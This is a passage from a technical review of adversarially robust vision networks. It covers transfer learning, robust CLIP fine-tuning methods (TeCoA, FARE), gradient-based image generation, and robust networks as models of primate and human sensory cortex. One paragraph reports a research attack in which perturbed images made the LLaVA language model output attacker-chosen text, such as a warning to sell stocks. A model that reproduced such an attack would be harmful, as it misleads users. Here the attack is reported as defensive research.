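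This is good evidence that robust networks depend less on texture, but it doesn't show that depending less on texture improves transfer. Salman and colleagues found that networks trained on Stylized ImageNet itself transferred worse than adversarially trained networks on every dataset compared, so learning to ignore texture is not enough to match the transfer performance of adversarial training.

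Another explanation is that robust features are cleaner, as the inversion experiments suggest. Utrera and colleagues looked for evidence with *influence functions*, which estimate how a test image's loss would change if one training image had slightly more weight:

influence = −g_trainᵀ H⁻¹ g_test

Here the two g's are the gradients of the loss on each image with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. After fine-tuning on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. Utrera and colleagues compare this to the way people learn from similar examples. But matching labels are weak evidence of human-like similarity, because any representation that separated the classes better would probably produce more matches.

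Cleaner features may also leave out useful information. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that features an attacker can easily alter are alone enough to classify biomedical images well above chance. Robust classifiers, which avoid these features, were less accurate. The experiment didn't involve transfer from ImageNet, but it gives reason to doubt that robust features suit every medical task.

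It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires adversarial perturbations. Utrera and colleagues found that pretraining with random noise of the same maximum length improved transfer too, though by less. But random noise disturbs a model much less than an adversarial perturbation of equal length, as in the coin-flip example, so the comparison doesn't show whether stronger noise would work as well.

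### A theory based on easy and hard tasks

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, proved that adversarial training can improve a linear network's representation. They assume many source tasks, each with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and images of the form

x = y·B·aₜ + noise

Each task t has its own vector aₜ of only r numbers, which a shared matrix B maps into a p-dimensional pixel space. A good representation recovers the r directions in B. The method finds a weight vector β of length at most 1 for each task, then extracts the r main directions from all these vectors.

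Let m be the average of yx over a task's training images. Standard training minimizes −⟨β, m⟩, so β points along m and has length 1. An ℓ2 attack adds ε‖β‖ to the loss. When β points along m, the loss is

‖β‖ (ε − ‖m‖)

The best β is unchanged if ‖m‖ is greater than ε and zero if ‖m‖ is smaller, so adversarial training drops tasks whose classes are too close together.

This helps because noise affects those tasks most. Suppose noise shifts m by 0.5 at right angles to its true direction. β is then off by 27° if m's true length is 1, but by only 3° if its true length is 10. Standard training gives both vectors equal weight, while adversarial training with ε = 3 keeps only the accurate one.

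Under ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty is ε‖β‖₁, which sets β to zero at every input where m is no larger than ε. This removes noise from irrelevant pixels. The theorem gives a clear improvement if only about s inputs matter to each task and s² is much smaller than p.

The result depends on these assumptions. For ℓ2 attacks, the easy tasks must together cover all r directions, or the representation will lose some that a new task needs. Deng and colleagues show that if all tasks are about equally difficult and there is no sparsity, standard training is already close to optimal, so adversarial training can improve little. ImageNet training is also quite different from this setting, since one deep network learns 1,000 classes together.

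The theory helps explain why transfer with a fixed representation behaves differently from fine-tuning. More labels for the new task can't improve a fixed representation, and robust models kept a large advantage on CIFAR even with all 50,000 training images. That advantage nearly vanished with the same number of images when fine-tuning could improve the representation.

### Regularization as an alternative explanation

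Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argue that transfer improves because of regularization, which limits the functions a network can learn, rather than robustness itself. Adversarial training is one of several kinds of regularization. In their counterexample, the images in both tasks all lie on the data manifold, so a network's behavior off the manifold can make the network fragile without affecting its accuracy on either task. They also report experiments in which more robust networks transferred worse.

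However, their theorem concerns *relative* transfer, the loss on the new task minus the loss on the original one, which can improve even when the network gets worse at both. Suppose the correct output is (1, 0) for the original task and (1, 1) for the new one, and the loss is the distance from the correct output. A network that outputs (1, 0) has losses of 0 and 1, a difference of 1. If regularization shrinks its output to (0.5, 0), the losses become 0.5 and 1.12, and the difference falls to 0.62. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why robust networks are more accurate on new tasks, although Xu and colleagues also report experiments on absolute performance.

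*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) gives a related explanation, that adversarial training reduces the Fisher information a representation contains about the image. Fisher information measures sensitivity to small changes, so the image can still be reconstructed from a representation that has little of it.

### Distribution shift

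A model that transfers better to a labeled dataset may not perform better when conditions change and there are no new labels. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* shows in a linear model that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features, such as a background that usually accompanies an object.

For example, suppose an object feature and a background feature both equal 1 for cows. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give an output of 1, but their ℓ2 norms are 1 and 0.71, so training against ℓ2 attacks favors using the background as well. If the background feature changes to −1 in a new setting, the second classifier's output drops to 0. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the relevant norm is 1 for both, so training doesn't favor using the background unless the background feature has a larger scale. A new linear layer trained on labeled images from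 the new setting could correct for the change.

### Whether robustness survives the transfer

All the accuracies so far are for unaltered images. Robustness can also transfer to a new task, most easily when the features are kept fixed. If no permitted perturbation moves the features h(x) by more than d, then none can move a linear output with weights w by more than ‖w‖d. The new classifier is therefore robust wherever its margin is larger than ‖w‖d. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the features and doesn't penalize a large d.

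Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, found that classifiers built on robust features inherit robustness. They also preserved this robustness during end-to-end fine-tuning by using methods designed to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) compared ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning starting from the same robust network. Linear probing preserved inherited robustness best, while the other methods got much of their final robustness from the adversarial fine-tuning.

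A similar pattern holds for networks without adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) studied ResNets, most of them pretrained without labels, and found that differences in their vulnerability on ImageNet largely persisted after linear probing on new tasks. For one of these networks, MoCoV3, attacks reduced accuracy by 54% on ImageNet and 56% on the new tasks.

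Full fine-tuning preserves robustness less reliably. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) found that networks made robust for ImageNet lost that robustness when fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked robustness while a standard vision transformer was fine-tuned on Caltech-256. Accuracy under a weak PGD attack (1/255) rose to about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to about 10%, while accuracy on unaltered images reached about 90%. The network had no robustness from adversarial pretraining to lose, so the decline suggests that fine-tuning itself taught it to use fragile features.

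### Comparison with newer pretrained networks

The 2020 studies compared robust ResNets with standard ones trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images. Many networks are now pretrained on far more data, often without human labels. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks, including self-supervised ones, CLIP image encoders and five adversarially trained networks. It adapted each to six small datasets with two kinds of adversarial training, which gave 80 combinations of network and training for each adaptation method. The ranking combined accuracy on unaltered images, on images altered by three kinds of attack, and on images with common distortions such as blur.

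| Adaptation | Best rank of an adversarially pretrained network |
|---|---|
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 1st (also 2nd and 3rd) |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 1st (also 2nd and 3rd) |
| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 9th |

A ConvNeXt with ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, ranked first after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, and a ConvNeXt with CLIP pretraining ranked fourth. The best total score with full fine-tuning was 53% higher than with linear probing. Adversarial pretraining therefore has an advantage when computing power is limited, but larger datasets and longer fine-tuning can outweigh it.

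The comparison somewhat disadvantages adversarial pretraining, because all five robust networks learned from the smaller ImageNet. An adversarially trained network with as much data as the winner might have ranked higher. The benchmark also used adversarial training for every new task, so it doesn't show whether robust features still give better *ordinary* accuracy. No recent study seems to have tested this directly against large self-supervised or web-trained networks. The advantage Salman and colleagues found is well supported for ImageNet ResNets with fixed features and low-resolution images, but it may not extend to the networks people would choose today.

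## Robust CLIP and other vision-language encoders

One of the pretrained networks people now reuse most is CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions. It has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and captions into vectors, called *embeddings*, in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and rewards the two encoders for giving matching pairs similar embeddings. For image xᵢ and its caption tᵢ, the loss is

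−log [ exp(s · cos(φ(xᵢ), ψ(tᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(φ(xᵢ), ψ(tⱼ))) ]

where s is a learned scale and the sum runs over all N captions. A second term does the same in the other direction, matching each caption to its image. With N = 32,768 in the original training, every image had to be matched to one caption out of tens of thousands.

A model trained this way can also classify images. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the model predicts the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no training on the new task.

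Once the captions are fixed, their embeddings work like the weights of a final layer, and CLIP is an ordinary image classifier with scaled cosines as its logits. CLIP was trained only on unaltered images, so nothing in its training limited how far a small change in the pixels could move φ(x). Even a small move in φ(x) can change the prediction. If an image has a cosine of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", multiplying the cosines by 100 gives "dog" a probability of 95%, but an attacker only has to overcome a difference of 0.03. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero on ImageNet and to practically zero on 13 other datasets.

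### Supervised and unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, made CLIP more robust with a method called TeCoA. It fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images, using the text embeddings of their class labels as fixed targets:

L_TeCoA = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [ exp(s · cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(tₖ))) ]

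Here t_y is the caption for the correct class, and the sum covers the classes in the training set. This is standard adversarial training with CLIP's text embeddings as the last layer. Robust accuracy rose by more than 31 percentage points on average across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this loss. It involves only the captions of the training classes, so fine-tuning can distort how images relate to all other text. It also depends only on cosines, so the length of an image's embedding can change freely. That doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but many larger models use the embedding without normalizing its length.

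Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the embedding of every attacked image close to the one the original CLIP gave the unaltered image:

L_FARE = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖²

Robust CLIP proved that if an embedding of length L moves by a distance d, its cosine with any caption changes by at most 2d/L. For an embedding of length 10, a move of 0.1 can change each cosine by at most 0.02. An image with cosines of 0.28 and 0.22 for its top two classes would therefore keep its label.

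Both methods used two passes through ImageNet with a ten-step attack, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. The table gives results for a large transformer version of CLIP, trained with two perturbation budgets and attacked at 4/255. The table also includes LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder. LLaVA's score is the average of two image-captioning measures and two measures of accuracy on questions about images.

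| Image encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, unaltered | 13 other datasets, attacked | LLaVA, unaltered | LLaVA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0% | 73.1% | 0% | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 55.2 | 24.0 |
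| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 65.0 | 26.3 |

TeCoA, which was trained with ImageNet labels, did best on ImageNet, while FARE kept more of CLIP's accuracy on other datasets. At the larger budget, the two were about equally robust on those other datasets. FARE led by half a point, almost entirely because of PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which both encoders were at chance even without an attack. Without PCAM, both averaged about 31%.

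FARE still lost a lot of accuracy on images unlike those in ImageNet. On satellite photographs, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with the larger budget. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) attributes part of TeCoA's drop in accuracy to overfitting to class labels, and replaces the labels with full captions.

Swapping the encoder changed LLaVA's behavior without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, such as a warning to sell one's stocks, by perturbing 25 images for each. With the original CLIP, the attack succeeded every time with perturbations of 2/255. With the FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255, it never succeeded, even with perturbations of 4/255 and 10,000 attack steps. However, LLaVA made more mistakes on unaltered images with these encoders. On a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in the picture, its score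 fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA.

### Pictures from captions

In a text-image model, a gradient can be aligned with any caption, not just with a fixed list of classes. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, computed the gradient of the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and a caption. For standard CLIP, the gradient looked like noise with a visible grid, caused by the transformer dividing the image into patches. Randomized smoothing removed the grid and improved the gradients somewhat, but adversarial fine-tuning gave the clearest gradients.

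Their fine-tuning used captioned web images and an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, enough to change every color value in the image by about one level. They chose this small budget because Aggarwal and colleagues had found readable gradients at small budgets, and because a larger one might have made CLIP forget more of what it had learned. CLIPAG was therefore meant more to have readable gradients than to resist attacks.

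It can also make a picture from a caption without an image generator:

1. Draw candidate starting images from a simple statistical model of low-resolution pictures, and keep the one that best matches the caption.
2. Make several copies of the image, each with random crops, shifts and color changes.
3. Change the pixels along the gradient that raises the copies' average cosine with the caption.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

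On 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this method had an Inception Score of 18.7 and an FID of 42.3. DALL-E, an image generator with 80 times as many parameters, had 17.9 and 27.5, and GLIDE, a later diffusion model, had an FID of 12.2. Like Santurkar and colleagues' classifier, the method compares well on the Inception Score but poorly on FID.

Robustness may not explain all of this. Standard CLIP can also produce recognizable pictures with enough help, as Fort and Whitaker showed, and the random copies in step 2 are a form of help. Ganz and Elad tested the effect of robustness with CLIPDraw, a program that draws with curves by following CLIP's gradient. They made 100 drawings from 100 captions and measured how often another CLIP model matched a drawing to its caption.

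| Drawings made with | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP, no random copies | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG, no random copies | 19% | 32% |
| Standard CLIP, random copies | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG, random copies | 52% | 72% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so the standard model's drawings were useless without the copies. With the copies, CLIPAG was clearly ahead according to one judge and barely ahead according to the other. Robust fine-tuning and random copies seem partly interchangeable, though the copies had the larger effect. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) similarly criticizes CLIPAG's pictures for often being unrealistic and depending heavily on the copies.

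In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a nearly uniform gray image and followed the plain gradient. Encoders trained with FARE or TeCoA produced recognizable features of the caption, while the standard encoder produced mostly noise. They also reconstructed 100 photographs from their embeddings, which are only 640 numbers long, and compared the reconstructions with the originals using DINO, a separate network trained without labels or text. The average cosine similarity was 0.07 for standard CLIP, 0.43 for FARE and 0.49 for TeCoA. These scores are better evidence than example pictures, and a separate network was needed because the similarity for standard CLIP's reconstructions was 0.99 when measured with its own embeddings.

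A robust text encoder has a similar property. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder and found that its embeddings became easier to turn back into text.

### Agreement with human similarity judgments

Croce and colleagues also compared CLIP's similarity judgments with people's. In a *two-alternative forced-choice* task, a person sees a reference image and two others, and chooses the one more similar to the reference. CLIP chooses the image whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the reference's embedding. Its score is the percentage of its choices that match the human ones, and guessing would give 50%.

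The encoders were tested on two datasets, NIGHTS and BAPPS. NIGHTS contains high-resolution synthetic images that vary in properties such as pose, viewpoint, color, shape and the number of objects. BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with distortions such as blur, and was used to develop LPIPS. None of the encoders in the table was trained on human judgments. The attacks changed the reference image by up to 4/255.

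| Encoder | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 transformer | 85.1% | 0% | 69.1% |
| The same with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% |
| The same with TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 0% | 68.2% |
| The same with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% |
| The same with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 transformer | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% |
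| The same with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% |

Robust fine-tuning improved agreement on unaltered images for every encoder but worsened zero-shot classification. With FARE, for example, the ConvNeXt's average accuracy on 13 classification datasets fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. The robustness looks genuine, because running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 100 didn't lower the FARE ConvNeXt's ℓ∞ score, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no further adversarial examples.

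R-LPIPS, the robust version of LPIPS, scored only 71.6% on NIGHTS, so the quality of the original network also matters a great deal.

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses meaningless features and emphasizes ones related to higher-level concepts. Another of their tests, on THINGS, gives little support for the claim about higher-level concepts. People pick the odd one out of three objects, which depends more on what the objects are than on how the pictures look. Standard CLIP agreed with people 50.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% after FARE and 48.1% after TeCoA. The improvement therefore seems to concern visible properties such as shape and color more than categories.

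Standard CLIP probably already contained much of the information needed for NIGHTS. When Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the whole ConvNeXt on the human judgments, the standard version reached 95.4% and the robust ones 95.3% and 95.0%. When they kept the encoder frozen and trained only a small network on top, the robust versions still scored higher, at 92.5% and 94.5% against 90.2% for the standard one. Robust features seem to make the relevant similarities easier to extract, but a standard encoder can learn to do the same from examples.

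### Robustness or the fine-tuning data

The robust encoders had seen ImageNet during fine-tuning and standard CLIP had not, so the extra images alone could explain the better agreement with people.

FARE's loss rules out the simplest version of this explanation. If ε is zero, the loss is the distance between the new and original embeddings of the same image, which is already zero when fine-tuning starts. No amount of ImageNet data would then change the encoder, so any improvement has to come from training on perturbed images.

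The gains on NIGHTS were similar for images generated from ImageNet classes and for those generated from other classes, so the choice of images does not seem to have made the encoder better only at familiar kinds of pictures. With FARE, the ViT-B/32 gained 6.6 points on the ImageNet part and 5.1 on the other, while the ViT-B/16 gained 4.8 and 6.5.

DINO is a useful comparison because it was already trained on ImageNet, so fine-tuning it with FARE introduced no new images. Its score rose by 2.9 points on BAPPS but only 0.7 on NIGHTS. The small gain on NIGHTS could mean that ImageNet contributed to CLIP's improvement, but DINO may also have had less room to improve, since it started at 90.2%, close to the robust CLIP encoders' final scores.

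TeCoA is harder to interpret because it uses labels and would change the encoder even with ε = 0. The right control is CLIP fine-tuned on the same labeled images without attacks. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) included such a network, but used it to compare classification. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning also makes CLIP somewhat less sensitive to pixel changes, although adversarial fine-tuning has a much larger effect. Some of TeCoA's gain could therefore come from ordinary supervised training.

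Croce and colleagues' main comparisons don't include this control. They also don't include FARE with random noise in place of attacks, which would show whether the perturbations have to be adversarial. In Feather and colleagues' metamer experiments, random perturbations of the same size helped much less than adversarial ones, but those experiments studied recognition, not similarity.

### Larger robust encoders

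Recent work has concentrated on reducing the loss of accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that methods like TeCoA depart too far from CLIP's original data and training objective. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with TeCoA and with FARE on the same captioned images. FARE was still more accurate on nearly all the unaltered test sets, so changing the data isn't enough to close the gap between the two methods. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering under natural rather than adversarial variation, and robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most cases.

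Using attacks from the start of training takes more compute. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) does this with a model called ΔCLIP, which learns to match captions with images that an attacker has altered to produce wrong matches. The paper reports that this largely preserves zero-shot performance, while light adversarial fine-tuning causes large drops.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared robust encoders of different sizes by training a mapping from each encoder's features to CLIP's embedding space. The largest were two AdvXL networks, from the same family as the billion-parameter robust ImageNet classifier. They had been trained adversarially on captioned web images before ImageNet and kept strong zero-shot performance after the mapping. Encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did worse. The two groups differ in the amount of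 data and whether they learned from text, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

Training from scratch would also allow a cleaner test of agreement with human similarity judgments. Researchers could train two encoders on the same captioned images, one with adversarial attacks and one without, and compare their scores on NIGHTS. Neither encoder would have had extra data, so any difference would come from the attacks.

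## Robust networks as models of the brain's sensory cortex

Neuroscientists can compare networks with the brain activity that leads to people's similarity judgments, as well as with the judgments themselves. They record brain responses to many images and test how well a network's activations predict them. Standard and robust networks predict responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. Differences appear when researchers use the networks to design new images or sounds and present these to animals or people.

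### Encoding models

An *encoding model* combines one layer of a trained network with a linear readout. If h(x) is the vector of activations that the layer assigns to image x, the predicted response of a neuron is w·h(x). The network usually stays fixed, and researchers fit only the weights w. The usual method is *ridge regression*, which minimizes

Σᵢ (rᵢ − w·h(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²

where rᵢ is the recorded response to image i. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it the fit would be hopeless, because a layer often has many more activations than there are recorded images. The score is the match between predicted and recorded responses for images left out of the fit. Even a perfect model can't score 1, because a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same image. The best possible score is the *noise ceiling*.

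These scores no longer separate networks well. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang et al., 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of networks predict high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another. This is partly because the readout can select and reweight whichever activations are useful, so networks with quite different features can get similar scores.

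Another reason is that features occur together in natural stimuli. Faces have both rounded outlines and skin texture, so a model that relies on outlines and a model that relies on texture make nearly the same predictions for photographs. Suppose one model's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with a neuron's responses and 0.99 with another model's predictions. The second model's correlation with the neuron must then be between 0.59 and 0.79, however different the two models are inside. If the two models' predictions were uncorrelated, the second model's correlation with the neuron could be anywhere from −0.71 to 0.71. A good test therefore needs stimuli for which the models' predictions differ.

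### Driving neurons in graded steps

Prince and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust one. They recorded from face-selective patches of a macaque's inferotemporal cortex (IT), the late visual area that Dapello and colleagues used to train networks. They fitted both encoding models to responses to 800 photographs, and at many recording sites the two had nearly identical scores on new images. They then tested whether each model could control the neurons:

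1. Choose the five most reliable recording sites and ten photographs.
2. For each site and each model, change every photograph along the gradient of the predicted response, producing 11 versions that should make the site fire at evenly spaced levels, some below and some above its response to the original.
3. Show the new images to the same monkey the next day.
4. Correlate the intended levels with the recorded firing.

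The average correlation was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's images emphasized connected face outlines, while the standard network's mostly changed local textures such as hair and fur.

Prince and colleagues also made *controversial* images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Wang's *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025) reports that images the standard model rated high and the robust model rated low reduced firing, while images with the opposite ratings increased it. So the two models share features that predict responses to photographs, but the features found only in the standard model seem largely spurious.

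A correlation shows whether firing follows the intended order and spacing, but not whether it reaches the intended levels, so a site whose firing changed only a tenth as much as planned could still have a correlation of 1. The main comparison also involved only ten sites and one pair of networks, but Wang described a larger version in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), with five macaques, recordings from IT and two earlier visual areas (V3 and V4), and ten networks. Most of the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently changed neurons' firing in the intended way, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The advantage is therefore not limited to one ResNet-50 or to face patches.

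### Sounds that divide the models

The same thing happens in hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared a standard speech network with a version adversarially trained on perturbed cochleagrams, using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For natural sounds, the two encoding models were about equally accurate, and their predictions were so highly correlated that no recording could have separated them.

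Prince and colleagues could tailor images to single sites, but designing separate sounds for thousands of voxels isn't practical. Skrill and colleagues instead looked for one set of sounds S that would divide the models everywhere in auditory cortex. They adjusted the sounds to minimize

Σᵥ [ cov(Aᵥ, Bᵥ)² + ½(var(Aᵥ) − Vᵥ)² + ½(var(Bᵥ) − Vᵥ)² ]

where Aᵥ and Bᵥ are the two models' predictions for voxel v across the set. The first term makes the predictions unrelated. The others push their variance toward a target Vᵥ, five times the variance for natural sounds, because predictions that hardly varied would be lost in the scanner's noise. The result was a mixture of speech-like sounds, sliding tones and dense clouds of tones and noise. The models also disagreed about these sounds in 20 people whose data had played no part in making them.

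Six new participants then listened to both natural and synthesized sounds in the scanner. For natural sounds, the two models were again almost equally accurate. For synthesized sounds, the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the robust model was slightly more accurate than it had been for natural ones, probably because the responses varied more. *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, an August 2026 preprint by Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, reports a substantial advantage for the robust model in every region tested. The brain's responses to natural and synthesized sounds also shared a simple overall organization, which the robust model reproduced.

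The test is harder on the standard model, even though the search treats both models alike, because changes that listeners barely notice can more easily alter a standard network's responses. The search may therefore have met part of the standard model's variance target with what are effectively adversarial examples. If so, the collapse to zero shows that the network's adversarial weaknesses survive the linear fit to the brain. The collapse doesn't extend to the sounds people normally hear, where the standard model did just as well as the robust one.

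### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear model to explain the gap between prediction and control. Prediction depends on w·x, the sum of an image's features weighted by w. Control depends on w, because moving the image along w is the quickest way to raise the predicted response. A model can predict responses well but control them poorly when some features hardly vary among natural images.

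Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 0.01. The neuron responds only to the first, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression returns (1, 5). The prediction error is 5x₂, which has a variance of 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, compared with 100 for the true response. The predicted and true responses have a correlation of 0.999, so the error is very hard to detect on natural images, but the angle between the estimated and true weights is about 79°.

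According to the fitted weights, the shortest change in the features that should raise the response by 10, or one standard deviation, is (0.38, 1.92). The first feature barely changes, while the second changes by 19 of its standard deviations, which takes it far outside the range found in photographs. The real neuron's response rises by 0.38, or 4% of the predicted increase.

A weight of 5 is also a plausible error. With 800 images and recording noise as large as the signal, ordinary regression would give a standard error of 0.035 for the first weight and 3.5 for the second, because natural images vary too little in the second feature to estimate its weight precisely. In photographs, the low-variance features are mainly fine detail. Wang and colleagues report that the models that fail at control tend to change images at high spatial frequencies, to which neurons respond weakly.

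The account also explains why some models whose own images fail to drive neurons can still predict which of another model's images will. If a better model produces the image (10, 0), the faulty weights correctly predict a response of 10, because the image contains none of the feature whose weight is wrong. On an image such as (−1, 2), the same weights predict 9, while the neuron's response falls by 1. Wang found this pattern with controversial images.

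Errors in the regression are probably only part of the explanation. The ridge penalty shrinks the weights of low-variance features most. With λ = 100, it would reduce the weight of 5 to 0.37 and the angle to about 20°. But if x₁ and x₂ are properties of the image and the network has a single activation equal to x₁ + 5x₂, a weight of 1 on this activation predicts just as well as before, and the gradient is still (1, 5). No penalty on the readout can correct this gradient, because the error is in the network. Adversarial training can correct it, since it discourages strong responses to changes that photographs rarely contain. Srinivas and colleagues proposed this reduction in off-manifold sensitivity as the reason for readable gradients, and it also seems the most likely reason why robust networks control neurons better.

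### Small perturbations in models of human fMRI

If standard networks carry such errors into their encoding models, tiny changes to an image should be able to change the predicted brain response a lot. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, tested this for three regions of human visual cortex that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively. They fitted encoding models to fMRI data from four people, using 14 standard networks and several ResNet-50s adversarially trained at different strengths.

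All the networks predicted the responses with similar accuracy. But ℓ2 perturbations of size 5, which people in a small pilot test couldn't detect, moved the standard models' predictions drastically, in one case from a typical response to a face to far outside the natural range. Shuffled versions of the same perturbations had almost no effect. The robust models were much more stable. (Robustness may have a price, however. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI responses* reports that adversarial training lowered the accuracy of brain predictions.)

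McNeal and Ratan Murty then tested whether the models were sensitive to the same image changes. For the 50 best voxels in a region, they calculated the matrix of derivatives of the predicted responses with respect to the pixels. Its leading singular vectors are the pixel patterns that change the predictions most. These patterns were almost unrelated from one standard network to another, and a perturbation made for one standard model had little effect on the others. The robust models' sensitivities were more alike.

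The researchers also let the perturbations grow until every model's prediction had changed by the same amount. The standard models still needed only invisible changes. The robust models' changes were visible and made sense for the brain region. Images became more or less face-like for the face region, and people merged into the background for the scene region.

McNeal and Ratan Murty take the agreement among robust models as a sign that they capture the directions the brain uses. But the robust models were all ResNet-50s trained in nearly the same way, which could be enough to explain the agreement. The perturbations that transferred well were also much larger than those made for standard networks. Random noise of the same size transferred less, but it is a weak control because it barely changes any model's responses.

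This study included no new recordings, which would be a better test. At the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* session (2026), McNeal and Ratan Murty presented a follow-up with 21 models, each scored by how well the directions it was sensitive to transferred to the other models. Scores improved markedly only above a threshold of robustness. High-scoring models also did better in closed-loop tests on both macaque and human fMRI data, which makes it less likely that the models agree only because they were trained similarly.

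### Robust networks that agree with each other but not with monkeys

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* shows that agreement among robust networks can be misleading. The study tests whether the same images are easy or hard to classify for a network and for a monkey's visual cortex, without fitting the network to the brain.

For two categories, such as cars and planes, the method reduces each set of recordings or activations to 25 dimensions and finds the direction that best separates the categories. An image's position along that direction is its *decision variable*. A car far out on the car side is easy to classify, and one near the middle is harder to tell from a plane. The *decision variable correlation* compares these positions for two observers within each category, so the observers don't score highly just because both can tell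 cars from planes. The method corrects for noise by splitting each set of neurons or activations in half.

The recordings came from V4 and IT in two macaques, which had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects from eight categories placed on natural backgrounds.

| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
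| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

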